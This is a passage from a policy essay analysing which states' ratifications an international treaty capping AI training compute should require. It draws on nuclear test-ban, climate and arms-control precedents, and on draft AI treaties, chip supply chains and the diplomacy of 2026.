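| How the benefit arises, with four states complying | Each of the four gets | The fifth gets |
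|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1 | 4 |
| Total effort, but the outsider undoes a quarter of it | 0 | 3 |
| Weakest contributor | −3 | 0 |

If the result depends on the states' total effort, the four should start without the fifth. If it depends on the weakest contributor, they should wait, because otherwise they would pay the full cost and gain nothing. The middle row covers problems in which a state outside the treaty undoes part of the members' work. The four still gain as long as it undoes less than a quarter of that work.

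Emissions belong near the top of the table. When a country avoids emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, it does the same good whether or not its neighbour joins in, but some factories may move to countries without limits and emit there instead. If this cancels only a small part of the cuts, a climate treaty is worth having without every large emitter. The other members of the Paris Agreement kept it going each time the United States left, which fits this view.

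Each country that clears its minefields and destroys its stocks prevents injuries, so the humanitarian benefit of a landmine treaty depends on total effort. The military result for a country that may have to defend a border depends on what its likely attacker does. Mozambique and Finland both joined the treaty, but only Finland had to consider the danger of giving up its mines while Russia kept its own.

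Barrett puts nuclear testing in another group, goods that depend on mutual restraint, but it too has parts that behave differently. Radioactive fallout, for example, accumulates with each test. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, needed only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to ratify it before it took effect, and all three were willing. France and China were unwilling to join, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty was still well worth having, because its three original members had carried out nearly all the earlier tests.

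Underground tests spread much less fallout, and the main fear today is that one test will provoke others, which is closer to the weakest-contributor case. Floyd warned in April 2026 that if the United States, Russia or any other country tested, others would follow. But no other country followed when North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, whereas Pakistan tested within weeks of India. The response seems to depend most on whether the state that tests is a direct rival. The United States, Russia and China would each probably gain little from restraint unless the other two also held back. Floyd has suggested that these three ratify together, which would address that problem better than waiting for all nine holdouts.

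### How long waiting is worth it

Even when a partial treaty is useful, a larger one may be worth waiting for. In the total-effort version of the example, each of the four states gets 1 a year if they start alone and 2 a year once the fifth joins. Suppose they count benefits over thirty years, and that starting alone would keep the fifth out for good. If they start now, each gets 30. If they wait five years and the fifth then joins, each gets 50, but if it never joins, they get nothing. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that it joins is above 60%. If the wait would last fifteen years, each would get only 30 even if the fifth were certain to join.

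Waiting is easier to justify when a treaty brings benefits before it takes effect. Suppose the monitoring and restraint in that period are worth 0.8 a year to each of the four states. Waiting five years for the fifth is then worthwhile if the chance that it joins is above 20%, because the four lose little in the meantime. This is the best defence of the test ban's long wait, though it depends on states continuing to refrain from testing and to fund the monitoring network.

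Even on those generous figures, negotiators in 1996 would have needed at least a one-in-five chance that every listed state would ratify within five years. India had told them in June that it would not sign.

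## What this means for an agreement among a few leading AI states

A treaty to limit advanced AI would need the United States and China more than the test ban needs most of its 44 named states. Companies in those two countries build most of the leading systems, and neither government is likely to restrict its companies while the other's continue. Researchers have drafted several treaties of this kind but have written little about which states would have to ratify them.

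### What the existing drafts provide

Most drafts limit the computation that developers may use to train an AI system, because systems trained with more computation tend to be more capable. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer carries out. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025.

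Miotti's ban would take effect sixty days after any two states had ratified it, even if those states were Iceland and New Zealand. If the United States then ratified and China did not, the cap would bind American companies thirty days later but not Chinese ones, and the United States would have to give six months' notice to withdraw. The United States would probably ratify only on condition that its competitors did too, as Britain did with the 1925 arms traffic convention.

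Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement centred on the United States and China. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. Their cap on new systems is also 10^24 FLOP. The two countries would be the only initial members of an Executive Council. Amendments and surprise inspections would need the council's consensus, so each country could veto an inspection of its own data centres. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP in any member country.

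None of the draft's fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force, although several duties run from that date. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, the agreement would therefore take effect only once every state that negotiated it had consented, unless those states agreed otherwise. If forty governments took part in the talks, any one of them could hold up an agreement built around two.

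This draft would also give states an unusual incentive to delay ratification. A state could keep any system it had trained before the treaty took effect, however large, and would face limits only on training it further. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models exceeded the cap by mid-2025. A government could therefore put off ratifying while its companies trained stronger systems. In 1996, some negotiators similarly suspected China of wanting time for more nuclear tests. Drafters could remove most of this incentive by moving the cut-off back to the date of signature.

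The draft's exit terms make the missing condition a more serious problem. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips before leaving. Because leaving would require giving up so much, early ratifiers would rely almost entirely on the entry-into-force rule for protection.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft from the same circle, shares power more widely. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, and provides for a fifteen-member council with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority could approve an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone.

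The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the European Union and Britain signed on the first day. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, so it can take effect even if neither the United States nor China ratifies it. That rule suits a human rights treaty, but this treaty does not limit the training of AI systems. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list it among the efforts that many researchers consider insufficient for the most dangerous systems.

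### Which states an AI treaty cannot do without

A state may be indispensable because the treaty exists to restrain its developers, or because the other members need its help to enforce the limits.

Only the United States and China are clearly indispensable to an agreement restraining AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause by the two countries might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead within a year if it accepted a cap alone.

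The gap in computing capacity is much wider. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Despite China's small share of capacity, a treaty that left its developers free would restrain very little, because they have stayed within months of the Americans with far fewer chips.

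Chip production involves other countries. Scher and colleagues describe most of this supply chain as it stood in 2025:

| Where | What its companies contribute |
|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them |
| South Korea | Much of the high-speed memory, a market that two or three companies dominate |
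| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals and other specialised materials and tools |
| China | Some notable AI chips, from a growing supply chain of its own |

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan matter mainly for enforcement. Without their cooperation, chips could reach developers outside the treaty, though a cap would not require any of them to give up an AI programme that rivals the American or Chinese ones. The United States already has some control over exports from all four, because chipmakers everywhere rely on American software, tools or parts, and it has used that control to restrict sales to China.

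The number of indispensable states also depends on where negotiators set the limit on training compute. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to regulate training above thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The same chips would reach 10^21 in less than a day but would need about twenty years for 10^25. A short list of states is at least possible with a limit of 10^25, but with a limit of 10^21, almost every country would have someone able to break it, which is too many countries to list.

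### A coalition that controls the chips

Some researchers think a treaty could work without universal membership if its members controlled the supply of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI rules. A government that stayed out could legally train any system it liked, but it would lack the chips to do so.

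The concentrated market for AI chips makes this plausible. Belfield notes that many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Scher and colleagues likewise propose that members normally approve chip sales to each other and refuse sales to outsiders. If that were not enough, members could stop outsiders from renting their computers or using their AI models.

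China makes some of its own chips, so a coalition without China could slow Chinese developers but could not hold them to a limit, and it would give them more reason to build their own supply chain. Members would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold before they could control them. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computation, and accepts that the case weakens if better methods reduce that need.

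Chip controls therefore work best against countries that must import chips. They could support an agreement between the United States and China, but they are a poor substitute for one. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* describes a November 2026 agreement among nine governments, including chip suppliers, to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. Beijing is unlikely to trust that group to enforce limits on both sides.

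### Why a treaty cannot name Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but a treaty that required its ratification would never take effect. China claims Taiwan as part of its own territory and would not ratify a treaty that listed it as a state. The UN Secretary-General, whom Miotti's draft appoints as depositary, follows the General Assembly's position on China and would not accept a ratification from Taiwan.

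Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to it, but has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan also belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and participates as a "fishing entity" in the commission that manages Pacific tuna.

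If drafters avoid naming Taiwan by requiring inspectors to be at work in every advanced chip plant before the treaty takes effect, they would still give Taiwan's government, and perhaps TSMC itself, a veto. It would be safer to begin these inspections soon after the treaty takes effect, under a separate arrangement with Taipei. In the meantime, the United States could use its export rules to limit where TSMC's chips go.

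### How quickly a list would go out of date

The test ban's negotiators took their list from tables of nuclear reactors, which take years to build. AI capacity can grow much faster. Finke reports that builders completed one frontier data centre in around four months, and that the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt site allows twelve months. A country with enough money and chips could build a frontier data centre in less than half the time even the Paris Agreement took to enter into force.

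Better methods add to the problem. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall to one twenty-seventh in three years. The sixteen H100 chips in their example would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but three years later they could produce an equally capable system in about 27 days. By then, a list of the countries with the largest data centres would leave out many states able to train such a system. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips.

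A description such as "every state with a data centre above a certain size" would keep the list of required states current, but the list could also grow before the treaty took effect. A government that disliked the treaty could gain a veto by building a data centre that large. Drafters would do better to name a fixed set of states whose ratification brings the treaty into force, and use other rules for states that become capable later.

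### Two names, and what each further name adds

If the treaty names only the United States and China, neither gains much new power. Each could already stop a cap by staying out, because the other would not accept a cap alone. The requirement mainly protects whichever ratifies first from being bound alone.

Even a treaty between two states can take years to enter into force, or never do so. American arms treaties with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, normally needed both countries to ratify. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles took effect within six months, but the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, took sixteen years. Two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, SALT II and START II, never took effect. In the United States, the obstacle is often domestic, since 34 senators can block a treaty.

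The first START treaty shows that adding a state to the list of required ratifiers can give that state bargaining power, even when the treaty does need it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union then broke up, leaving such weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia, and all four became parties. Russia would not complete its ratification until Ukraine joined the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons. Ukraine, which had good reasons to bargain, held out for security assurances, aid and compensation for the material in its warheads, and the treaty took effect only in December 1994.

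The Netherlands could be in a similar position if an AI treaty named it. Its ratification would matter because one Dutch company makes a machine that the other members need, and the Dutch government could ask for a seat on the Executive Council in return for ratifying. Under MIRI's rules every council member has a veto, so the Netherlands could give up its power to stop the treaty from taking effect and gain a permanent veto over inspections and amendments. Japan and South Korea could also ask for seats.

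Finke's analysis assumes that China and all the members of NATO sign. If the treaty also required all 33 of them to ratify, the chance that every one did so would be below one in five, even if each had a 95% chance of ratifying. A similar rule has caused delay in NATO, where every existing member must approve a new one. Sweden applied in May 2022 and did not join until March 2024. Turkey withheld its approval while it sought action against Kurdish groups and a sale of American fighter jets, and Hungary held out even longer.

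The laboratory games suggest that naming the two leaders helps only if both prefer mutual limits to none. The United States and China would both prefer limits if their leaders believed that a race could end with AI that nobody controls. But a government that expects to win the race safely has as little reason to join as India had in 1996, and naming it will not change its mind. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

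### Three possible clauses

A treaty to cap the training of AI systems could use any of these rules for entry into force:

- The treaty starts thirty days after both the United States and China have ratified.
- It starts when both have ratified and the ratifying states together hold 95% of the world's AI computing capacity.
- It starts when both have ratified. Other states then have a fixed time to join, after which members stop selling them AI chips and the equipment to make them.

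| Rule | If the United States or China refuses | If another important state delays | If a new state becomes capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named states | No treaty | The treaty starts without it | It can stay out at no cost |
| Two named states and 95% of capacity | No treaty | It may hold up the start | Before the start, its new capacity can put 95% out of reach |
| Two named states, then export limits | No treaty | The treaty starts without it, and it later loses chip imports | It loses chip imports unless it joins |

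No clause here allows the treaty to take effect without both leaders, which is probably right for a cap on the most powerful systems. If the danger is that anyone might build an uncontrollable system, safety depends on the least restrained developer, as in Barrett's weakest-contributor problems. Other duties are useful even with fewer members. Britain, Japan and Canada would gain from warning one another about serious AI incidents even if China did not take part. Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide the subject among several agreements, and a separate treaty on incident reports could take effect after any ten or twenty ratifications.

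Requiring ratification by two named states and nothing else is the simplest rule and the quickest to satisfy. Its weakness is that a country outside the treaty could later catch up. If the 2025 estimate is right, the two leaders would have a couple of years before that happened, and they would have to use that time to bring others in. They would still be better off than if they had named five more states and spent those years waiting for them to ratify while their own companies raced.

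Requiring a share of computing capacity adds little protection, though it looks more rigorous. If the United States has 75% of capacity and China 15%, they hold 90% together, so a threshold at or below 90% adds nothing once both have ratified. At 95%, states with half of the remaining 10% would also have to join, and any group with more than half of it could block the treaty.

The world's total capacity would also change while governments waited. Suppose states with 94 of the world's 100 units of capacity have ratified, and a state with 2 more is about to. If a country outside the treaty builds 2 new units first, the ratifying states will have 96 of 102 units, or about 94%, and the treaty still cannot take effect. Governments could freeze the figures at a set date, as the Kyoto Protocol did with 1990 emissions, but the figures would be out of date within months.

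Each state's share of computing capacity would also be hard to check. Under MIRI's draft, members register their large groups of chips within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, but a condition based on computing capacity would need that register beforehand. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two leading states to suspect the other of hiding chips, so the count could become a reason for delay. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American capacity.

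Export limits are a better way to handle a state that delays ratification. The treaty can start without that state, and staying out then hurts it, as it hurt chemical companies in states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The harm would grow over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years. India's 1996 legal objection has little force here, since members would be limiting their own sales and would place no duty on the outsider.

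The deadline for other states to join is hard to set. In a year, a government could stockpile chips and build two or three data centres, but many parliaments could not ratify the treaty in four months. Members could avoid this problem by limiting chip sales to non-members from the first day, with an exception for any state that lets inspectors track its chips while its parliament considers the treaty.

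Export limits would put much less pressure on the countries that supply the industry. If the Netherlands stayed out, members could refuse it chips, but they would still want Dutch machines, and Dutch companies could sell to other outsiders. The two leaders would therefore need an understanding with the main suppliers before the treaty took effect. They would also have to be careful about sales to members, because a state might join, build its own supply chain and then leave. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would require the council's consent for each transfer of chipmaking equipment.

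Even with export limits, the United States and China would want a way out if an outsider caught up. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, to match the shortest time needed to build a data centre, so that members could respond before they lost their lead. MIRI's terms, twelve months' notice and the loss of the chips, would make each country more confident that the other would stay, but more nervous about countries outside the treaty. The better the treaty controls outsiders' access to chips, the more easily its members can accept strict exit terms.

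### The diplomacy of late 2026

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments could probably agree on general principles in that time and let the framework take effect after a modest number of ratifications. But a simple threshold would also let a cap on training take effect without the United States or China, while a conference that worked by consensus would let any participant block the text, as India did in Geneva.

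Smaller groups have moved faster. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared warnings of serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call was too weak.

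Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The companies' support may make it easier for Washington to accept limits later, but companies cannot ratify a treaty, and a future American government could let their competitors ignore the promise. The signatories acknowledged in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

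Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 is a more promising place to discuss a cap than the Paris group because the United States, China, Japan and South Korea all belong to it. The Netherlands is represented only through the European Union, and Taiwan is not represented at all, so the main chip suppliers would need separate talks.

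The test ban talks made the mistake of leaving the rule for entry into force until the end, and a one-year timetable would tempt negotiators at an AI conference to do the same. The conference could avoid this by asking the United States and China at the outset whether each would accept limits if the other did. If either said no, the conference could work on incident reporting and testing, which do not need both countries, instead of writing a cap that neither would ratify.

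The two governments could also start with steps short of a treaty. In November 2024 their presidents made a joint political commitment that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with further joint declarations, then adding secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs, and introducing limits only later. The early steps need no ratification, so neither a third country nor 34 senators could use a ratification clause to delay them.
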